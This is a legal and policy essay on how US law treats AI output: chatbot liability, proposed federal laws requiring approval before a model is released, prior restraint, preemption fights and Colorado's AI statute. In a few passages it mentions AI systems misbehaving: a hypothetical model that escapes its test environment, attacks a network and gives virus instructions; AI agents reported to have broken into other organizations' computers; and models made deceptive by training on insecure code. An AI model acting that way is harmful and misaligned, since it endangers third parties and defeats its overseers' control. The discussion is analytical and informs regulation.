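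There are reasonable arguments that Section 230 protects chatbot output. Courts have protected search engines that show short extracts from other people's pages, and a chatbot that accurately quotes a libelous article is doing something similar. A company could also argue that the user's prompt determined what the model wrote. These arguments are strongest when the chatbot closely repeats a source, and weak when it gives advice in its own words. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss *Garcia*.

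AI companies also risk contradicting themselves if they invoke both Section 230 and the First Amendment. To use Section 230, a company must argue that the AI's output came from someone else, but to claim a First Amendment right as an editor, it must argue that the output reflects its own choices. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled on a case against TikTok, whose app had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who then died attempting it. *Moody* had just treated a platform's feed as the platform's own expression, so the court concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and Section 230 did not cover it. An AI company can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, but not every court will accept that argument.

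### Product design and the social-media trials

Lawyers suing social media companies got around both defenses by challenging the design of the product rather than anything said on it. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). A Snapchat filter displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many teenagers believed the app rewarded them for going above 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a crash while using it. The Ninth Circuit let their parents sue. The suit did not treat Snap as a publisher, because the company could have met its duty to design a safe product without checking or removing any posts.

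The same reasoning can defeat a First Amendment defense, because a suit over a feature that would be dangerous regardless of what users post does not punish any message. Judges have applied this reasoning to each feature separately. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, the judge ruled in 2023 that families could sue over missing parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but she dismissed claims over some features that she considered part of publishing.

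Juries heard the first of these cases in early 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for an addiction that began in childhood and harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for the larger share. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law for misleading people about how safe its apps were for children.

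The verdicts showed that jurors will accept the design theory, which matters a great deal to a company facing thousands of similar suits, but they did not decide whether the theory is constitutional. A jury decides facts, other courts need not follow its verdict, and both companies said they would appeal. A settlement also leaves the constitutional question unanswered, and Meta had reached one over young people's use of its apps by the end of August, according to MPR News.

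### Liability for protected speech

Lyons thinks most chatbot output is protected speech, but he denies that this makes AI companies immune from liability. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), he notes that a chatbot's defamation is no more protected than a newspaper's. States can also pass content-neutral rules on matters such as data collection, and these rules need only survive intermediate scrutiny. But Lyons doubts that design claims like those in *Garcia* are really about design. He compares them to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which a dead soldier's father sued protesters for emotional distress after they picketed the funeral with hateful signs. The rule the father relied on did not mention any message, but the Supreme Court still ruled for the protesters because the signs' message had caused the distress. Lyons argues that the harm alleged in *Garcia*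 likewise came entirely from what the chatbot said.

This objection is much stronger for chatbots than for Snapchat's speed filter. A useful test is whether the complaint would still make sense if the chatbot had said something else. A complaint about missing age checks would, but a complaint that the chatbot encouraged a suicide depends entirely on what it said. The social-media verdicts may therefore help AI plaintiffs less than they hope, because much of what a chatbot does is produce words.

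But Lyons probably goes too far in expecting strict scrutiny whenever words cause the harm. The protesters in *Snyder* spoke about public issues beside a public street. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide, and it rejected her free-speech defense. A chatbot's private messages to one vulnerable teenager are closer to her calls than to a protest sign. But Carter knew what she was urging him to do. A court that applied her case to an AI company would have to decide what the company knew, a question Minnesota's law does not address.

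Free-speech groups object more broadly that liability changes what AI companies allow long before anyone wins a case. FIRE warns that developers will suppress lawful output or restrict what their models can do to avoid legal risk. The Star Tribune quotes a similar complaint from X that under Minnesota's election law "there is no penalty for erring on the side of too much censorship". Minnesota's nudification law already provides some evidence of this effect. xAI told the court that it would have to restrict Grok's image editing in the state, and eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that it did so after the law took effect.

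How much lawful output companies block depends on the liability rule. A company facing $500,000 per picture regardless of fault has every reason to switch off a whole feature. If it owes damages only when it was careless, it can avoid liability by taking care, and a jury will consider how useful the feature was. Even under a negligence rule, cautious companies will refuse some harmless questions about medicine or suicide, because they can't know in advance what a jury will call careless. But doctors and newspapers already face liability for carelessness when they injure private people, and it has not stopped them from giving advice or printing news.

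## Government approval before an AI model is released

A permit requirement keeps a product from the public until the government is satisfied that it is safe enough, whereas liability makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone. Permit requirements are the binding rules furthest from the light-touch tradition, but they are common in American law. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of each airliner, and a nuclear reactor cannot run without a license.

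Requiring government approval for drugs and airliners raises few First Amendment problems because they are not speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is, requiring a permit to release a model could raise a First Amendment problem because it would resemble the licensing of books in early modern England.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to give the government power over the release of AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

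| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main rule on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one that seems too dangerous |
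| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that amounts to full licensing, under which a developer must wait for government approval before releasing a model.

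The SAFE AI Act also goes further by having the government test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. The government could also limit how fast companies' models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose an immediate danger, according to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

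The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI can train a more powerful successor by itself.

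Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a separate draft in September, which combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block model releases. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as would a House draft from June (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The three bills in the table would not override stronger state laws.

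### What the courts require of a permit to publish

The basic rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

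The Court did not forbid film licensing. It objected that an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to start a lawsuit, persuade a judge that the film was lawful and wait as long as the courts took. A licensing system for films therefore needed three safeguards:

- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the license or go to court to stop the film.
- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
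- The court must rule promptly, and the censor may hold the film back only briefly in the meantime.

A licensing law also needs clear standards. In 1963 the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth led a march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city could refuse permits on grounds as vague as "decency", "good order" or "convenience". The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1969 because officials with that much discretion can favor the marchers they like.

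The requirements are looser when a permit doesn't depend on what people say. In 2002 the Court upheld Chicago's permits for park events of more than 50 people without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards. The city still had to give officials adequate standards for deciding and let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

The best-known application of prior restraint law to software is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and posting it online as an export, so he needed a license. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The court reasoned that cryptographers explain their ideas to one another in source code, the form of a program that people can read, so the license requirement was a prior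 restraint. It failed the *Freedman* test because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought national security or foreign policy required it, some applications had no firm deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

*Bernstein*, often cited for the rule that "code is speech", carries little legal authority. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion a few months after issuing it, to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. The court had also limited the opinion to source code and said that not all software is expressive.

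The government again used export controls on software in June 2026, this time on AI. PYMNTS reports that the White House imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models over security concerns, blocking their release. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, calls the resulting ban on foreigners using Fable 5 "chaotic". *Bernstein* would help a challenger show that an export license needs deadlines and a route to court. It would help less in showing that the First Amendment applies at all, because Fable customers see the model's answers but don't read its code.

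### What software communicates and what it does

After *Bernstein*, two other appeals courts accepted that source code can be speech but let the government regulate its effects. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit ruled that a law professor's encryption code was protected but that a court must also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because anyone could run the program without understanding its code, and the order targeted the unlocking rather than any idea about it.

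*CFTC v. Vartuli*, a 2000 Second Circuit decision, is probably more useful to a regulator. A company sold Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and urged them to follow the program's signals without second-guessing. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) required sellers of such advice to register with it, and the company argued that this amounted to requiring a license to speak. The court disagreed because customers were supposed to obey "buy" and "sell" mechanically, as a machine obeys commands, without thinking about them. It suggested that the answer might be different for someone who bought the program to study it.

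An AI agent that trades currencies or runs commands on other computers resembles the trading software Recurrence, but a chatbot that explains currency markets does not, because the reader may think about the answer and reject it. One model can do both jobs, so requiring a permit for the whole model restricts both. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving the chatbot and withholding permission only for the version that acts on its own.

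The fullest analysis of release permits is Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025). Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Mark and Scher favor restrictions, but they take the legal obstacles seriously.

Mark and Scher divide a model into algorithms and weights. The algorithms are the instructions for training and running the model. Engineers write them in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects them, as it protected Snuffle. The weights are the numbers, up to trillions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine its answers. Nobody writes them one by one or uses them to explain an idea to a colleague. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the form of a program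 that a machine runs, and think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them.

The conclusion that weights are not speech may be right, but the fact that people cannot read them is a weak reason for it. A film on a computer is also a long string of numbers that no one can read, yet a state that banned the file would be banning the film. The better argument, from *Vartuli*, is that weights are part of a machine that does things. A film file always plays the same film, whereas a model's weights can produce a sonnet, a diagnosis or an attack on a power company. Still, publishing weights gives the public a means of producing text, and the 1983 newspaper case on paper and ink shows that courts will protect the means of producing speech if a law singles it out. A permit law that relied entirely on the claim that weights are not speech would therefore be at considerable risk in court.

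Physical equipment is easier to regulate. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all. On that view, the SAFE AI Act's limits on what goes into developing a model would be safest from a First Amendment challenge if they applied to chips and computing time.

### Secrecy orders on research

Some people worried about AI want the government to license models and also classify dangerous research. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen using public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

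The government tested this power in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified material, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that the risk of nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication outweighed the loss of some press freedom if he wrongly blocked it.

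The order lasted about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much the same information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The Supreme Court has been less favorable to the government. In 1971 it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat that standard as the main obstacle to classifying AI research. The government could point to actual hydrogen bomb explosions, but in 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI.

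The government has better evidence now than it had then, because in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. But the break-ins show only that a running system can cause harm. To stop a scientist from publishing a paper, the government would have to show that the paper itself would lead directly to disaster. A new training method usually becomes dangerous only after other people make many further decisions and use a great deal of computing power.

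Voluntary secrecy raises no First Amendment problem, because the amendment does not bind private researchers. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard held back a paper, and American scientists also withheld their finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. AI companies can also keep their discoveries secret. The government can require secrecy in research it funds much more easily than in research it doesn't.

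### The case that a permit is censorship

Mark and Scher conclude that a permit requirement for releasing models would be an administrative prior restraint, a licensing system that courts may allow if it has proper safeguards. Opponents consider this too generous. They argue that a law forbidding publication without an official's approval is the classic form of censorship, even if the official runs a safety test first.

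One argument against permits is that the government could use them to punish companies it dislikes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would probably do this, and thinks the danger is especially high because people use AI to create expressive content. The regulator in all three bills would sit in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at any time. An official who wanted a chatbot to be kinder to the president could pressure the company by asking for another month of tests, without giving the real reason.

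The administration's conduct in 2026 gives this worry some support. An executive order of June 2 set up a review of advanced models, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). The order expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor. By October, the administration still had not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

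The First Amendment applies even when such a system is informal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful prior restraint, though no one had formally banned a book. A permit law with written standards would therefore be easier to defend than the informal arrangement it replaced. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a newsletter post, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an earlier White House order that limited access to Mythos. Mowshowitz calls a system of permission for new models a prior restraint, but accepts that one could be right "if implemented well".

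Opponents also argue that a safety test cannot be kept separate from what a model says, since nearly everything a language model does begins as text. Training a model to change one behavior can also change others. In one experiment described by Mark and Scher, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Standard safety training can also shift a model's political leanings. A developer that retrains a model to pass a government test may therefore change its answers on subjects the government never mentioned.

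Mark and Scher reply that the purpose of the test matters. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, which is censorship of an idea. By contrast, a test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon is meant to stop an attack. Their argument answers the complaint about side effects well, because courts routinely accept incidental effects on speech when a law has another purpose. It is weaker where the test directly examines text. In *Chiles*, Colorado failed to defend its therapy law as a regulation of treatment, so a government can't count on avoiding strict scrutiny by calling written instructions conduct. Mark and Scher acknowledge that a court may well apply strict scrutiny to the parts of a test that examine text.

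### Why Congress would have to write the power itself

Even if a permit system survived a free speech challenge, it could fail without clear authorization from Congress. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has become much less willing to find large powers in old or vague statutes.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not clearly authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to reorganize the power industry. A seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act told the agency to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency had decided that this included shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point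 to clear permission from Congress.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a smaller power, a federal agency's authority to make herring boats pay for the government-approved observers they carried. The fisheries statute did not specify who should pay on those boats. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, though Congress may still expressly leave certain choices to an agency.

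Together these rulings leave agencies little chance of requiring AI permits under existing law. An agency might argue that releasing an untested model is an "unfair" practice under the FTC's statute, but Congress wrote that ban for dishonest sellers long before AI existed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the White House's current system already operates "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". If a company challenged the system, that lack of authority could matter as much as the First Amendment.

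A new statute would solve most of this if Congress made it specific. The statute should state that the regulator may withhold approval, describe the models and dangers it covers, and expressly let the regulator update technical thresholds. It should also spell out details that look minor. For example, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the fisheries agency put observers on boats, and after *Loper Bright* its sponsors would be wise to specify who pays them.

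It is harder to write a law that makes regulators act quickly. To issue a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the important ones and then defend the rule in court. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Mark and Scher regard this mismatch as the largest obstacle to release permits, ahead of the First Amendment.

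Congress can shorten the process by letting an agency issue temporary rules first and take comments later. A decision on one company's application does not need a public comment period. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues call that delay the act's biggest problem.

Staffing could cause delays even after the rules are in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warns that a requirement to test before release will be effective only if the government's AI testing center has the people and tools to keep up. Because there are only about five leading developers, the institute thinks direct government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This argument favors the SAFE AI Act's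 approach over the MONITOR Act's.

### The MONITOR Act in court

Suppose the MONITOR Act becomes law and a developer applies to release a model. A verification organization reports that the model broke out of its test environment, attacked another company's network, and gave a novice clear instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The regulator refuses approval and adds in an internal memo that the model is "unfair to the president", and the developer sues.

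**Authority.** A developer who argued that the regulator lacked authority to require approval would probably lose, because a statute requiring approval before release would provide the clear permission needed under *West Virginia v. EPA*. Disputes would more likely be about what the statute covers, such as whether a slightly modified version of an approved model is a new model. Judges would decide that question themselves unless the statute expressly left it to the regulator.

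The two sides would dispute whether a law requiring approval before release restricts speech. The government would argue that model weights are machinery and that it is licensing a product. The developer would emphasize that the model produces text its users want to read. A cautious court could assume that the First Amendment applies and go on to the next question, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case.

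Courts should treat the three grounds for refusal differently. Attacking a network is an act, so a refusal based on the break-out would face intermediate scrutiny at most. The virus instructions are dangerous because of their content, so a refusal based on them would probably face strict scrutiny. Refusing a model because of its remark about the president is viewpoint discrimination, and a refusal that depended on the remark would be unlawful however dangerous the model was. The regulator would have to show that it would have refused for the other two reasons alone.

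If a court treated the permit as a license to speak, it would look for a short deadline, clear standards and prompt access to a judge. The June executive order's 30 days would be a sensible limit. An open-ended review would have the same flaw as the export license in Bernstein, and so would a standard as loose as "consistent with national security". A slow private verifier could also delay a release before the regulator's deadline began to run. The government should also carry the burden of proof. That would be awkward for a safety law, since the Food and Drug Administration makes the drug company prove that its product is safe. Congress could compromise by requiring the developer to supply test results and the regulator to justify a refusal.

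Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and a narrow restriction. Preventing a man-made epidemic is plainly a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist organizations. The Court did not demand proof that a particular lesson would cause an attack, so *Holder* would help a regulator that has to predict harm. To keep the restriction narrow, Mark and Scher advise defining exactly which information is high-risk and borrowing categories from the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic already use.

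The developer's best reply would be that the rival bills contain milder measures. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without making every developer wait for approval, and the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders could stop one after release. This argument is strong for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch the service off within minutes. It fails for a model whose weights the developer wants to publish, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The argument that a permit is necessary is therefore strongest for open release, where the developer also has its strongest claim to be publishing something.

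Under *Moody*, a trade association that challenged the whole MONITOR Act on its first day would have to show how the act applied to many kinds of models. But when a licensing law gives officials unlimited discretion, courts have long let people challenge it on its face without first applying for a license and being refused. Clear standards would therefore make a refusal easier to defend and make the act harder to strike down before anyone has used it.

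## Whether states, Congress or the President may set the rules

The Constitution partly determines whether states or the federal government should write AI rules. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, including the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The president mostly carries out laws that Congress has passed. The First Amendment binds states and the federal government alike, so it doesn't determine which of them should write the rules.

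Both sides of the debate over state AI laws appeal to limited government. Supporters of a single national standard want companies to answer to one regulator instead of fifty, while opponents want to stop the federal government from taking over decisions that states can make themselves.

### One standard or fifty

An AI company usually trains one model for the whole country. If states disagree about what the model must do, the company may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, leaving people in Texas under rules written by legislators they didn't elect. Complying with many laws is also harder for a small company than for Google. The framers faced a similar problem after independence, when states taxed and obstructed each other's trade, and they gave Congress power over commerce partly for that reason. More recently, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, and its attorney general,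 Phil Weiser, have both complained about a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation", as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The best-known argument for state laws comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who compared a state to a laboratory that can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Nobody knows yet which AI rules work, and a bad state law does less damage than a bad federal one. States also act when Congress doesn't. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades.

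Both arguments depend on the kind of law. Colorado can experiment with rules on how local employers use AI, because researchers can compare the results with Utah's. They learn much less from a law that changes a model everywhere. The patchwork is a smaller problem when states copy each other, as New York largely did when it rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53.

### State laws that affect other states

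Courts may strike down a state law that unduly burdens interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause because judges infer it from Congress's unused power to regulate that trade.

In the 1990s the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits states' power to burden interstate trade, looked like a serious threat to any state regulation of the internet. New York had made it a crime to send minors harmful sexual material online. In *American Library Association v. Pataki* (1997), Loretta Preska, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, blocked the law without reaching the free-speech claim. A person in Oregon who posted a picture that was lawful there could break New York law, because New Yorkers could see it. Preska concluded that the state was regulating conduct outside its borders, that the burden on trade outweighed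 the small local benefit, and that the internet, like the railroads, needed uniform national rules. Several appeals courts later struck down similar laws partly on this ground, but in 2001 Washington State's highest court upheld the state's ban on deceptive commercial e-mail.

The Supreme Court removed much of the basis for *Pataki* in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. California eats about 13% of the country's pork and produces almost none of it, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. Justice Gorsuch noted that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behavior elsewhere. He wrote that the doctrine is mainly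 meant to stop states from favoring their own businesses, and California's law treated all pork alike.

The producers also relied on a 1970 test under which a court strikes down even a neutral law if its burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument 5–4, although six justices wanted to keep some form of the test and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of those five, Justice Barrett, voted against them because she did not think a judge could weigh money against moral concern for pigs. An AI company might argue that compliance costs and safety benefits are easier to compare, but a judge might similarly doubt that courts can weigh those costs against a small chance of catastrophe.

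After *Ross*, a state can probably regulate the AI that people use or buy there, even if a developer then changes its product nationwide. A disclosure law is especially likely to be upheld, since a developer can publish one document for everybody. A state law that exempted local start-ups and burdened their out-of-state rivals would probably fail. A law on how a company in Texas trains a model that it never offers in the regulating state might also fail, because *Ross* did not approve direct regulation of business with no connection to the state.

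State laws that contradict each other are harder to comply with. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. Similarly, one state might require a chatbot to answer a medical question that another requires it to refuse. A company can often comply with both laws by checking where the user is, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's image editing in Minnesota. Checking the user's location doesn't help if two states make conflicting demands about how to train the model.

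### The fight over preemption

Since the courts will probably leave most state AI laws standing, opponents have asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium, including Colorado's, though that state's governor, Jared Polis, supported it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a version of the moratorium to federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitation. Blackburn backed out, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

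The opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost. By November Republicans were circulating similar language again, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Republicans hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out.

A bare moratorium might also have had a constitutional weakness. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Congress could probably avoid the problem by giving AI developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. The Court has read the 1978 law that stops states from regulating air fares as giving airlines a similar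 right.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump tried to bypass Congress with Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

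An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself override a state law. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and regulations that a statute authorizes can do that. The task force can sue, but it needs a legal claim and a judge who accepts it. The broadband penalty can also be challenged, because the power to attach conditions to federal grants belongs to Congress. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not, without Congress's permission, withhold grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement. The order can still influence a state legislature that doesn't want to risk a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

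The administration tried two other approaches in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state AI law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The theory, taken from the executive order, is that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful output forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The statement would probably carry little weight in court, because it isn't a regulation and, since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer owe special deference to an agency's reading of its statute.

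A June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered states more in return for giving up power. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said that California's training-data law would be overridden, while SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Large developers would have had to publish similar safety frameworks under federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the new duties. Carson objected that the draft made the federal rules a maximum instead of a minimum, since no state could respond to a danger that appeared during those three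 years.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. Broadband Breakfast describes it as barring new state duties for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November 19 revision would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. A bill would still have to pass the Senate and get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The parties also disagree about preemption, as they did over privacy. Even under Trahan's version, courts could face the difficult question of whether a state law is "more protective" if it requires stricter audits than the federal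 act but allows slower incident reports.

### Colorado's law on biased decisions

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or strongly influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. The law required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended differences in how a system treated people of different races or sexes. Developers also had to disclose how they trained a system and what discrimination it might cause. Businesses had to assess the system's effects and tell people when it helped make an important decision about them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and the legislature later delayed its effective date to June 30, 2026.

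xAI sued on April 9. It argued that the law compelled its speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened its users' speech. (It also made a Commerce Clause claim, which looks weak after *Ross* if the law protects only people in Colorado.) The speech claim was strongest against the duty to describe possible discrimination, since that asks a company to predict harm, much like the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in November. It was weaker against the duty of care. A lender that rejects an applicant because of a score has done something to that person, and even Barthold accepts bans on using a model to discriminate in hiring.

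The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24 with a different claim, that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to discriminate. It made two arguments:

- By punishing unintended differences between groups, the law pushed companies to adjust their systems by race or sex, which is itself discrimination.
- The law exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so it allowed discrimination against everyone else.

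The first argument has some force, and Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar concern in 2009. But federal employment law has held companies liable for unintended differences since 1971, so a court that fully accepted the argument would threaten much more than Colorado's statute. The second argument must overcome the state action principle, under which a state does not usually violate the Equal Protection Clause by leaving private conduct alone. To support it, the department could cite a 1967 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California measure because it encouraged private housing discrimination.

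Colorado replaced its AI law before any court decided xAI's challenge to it. Attorney General Phil Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge ruled on a preliminary injunction, which xAI would request after Weiser finished writing regulations. A magistrate judge approved a pause on April 27. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law requires notices and records and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools influence important decisions. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws, according to DLA Piper (2026).

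Federal pressure probably sped up the change more than it caused it. A LexBlog post notes that Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law, and attributes most of the substance of the change to business pressure and the governor's working group. The episode resembles the history of privacy law, in which companies often weakened bills that courts had never ruled on.

### The government as a customer

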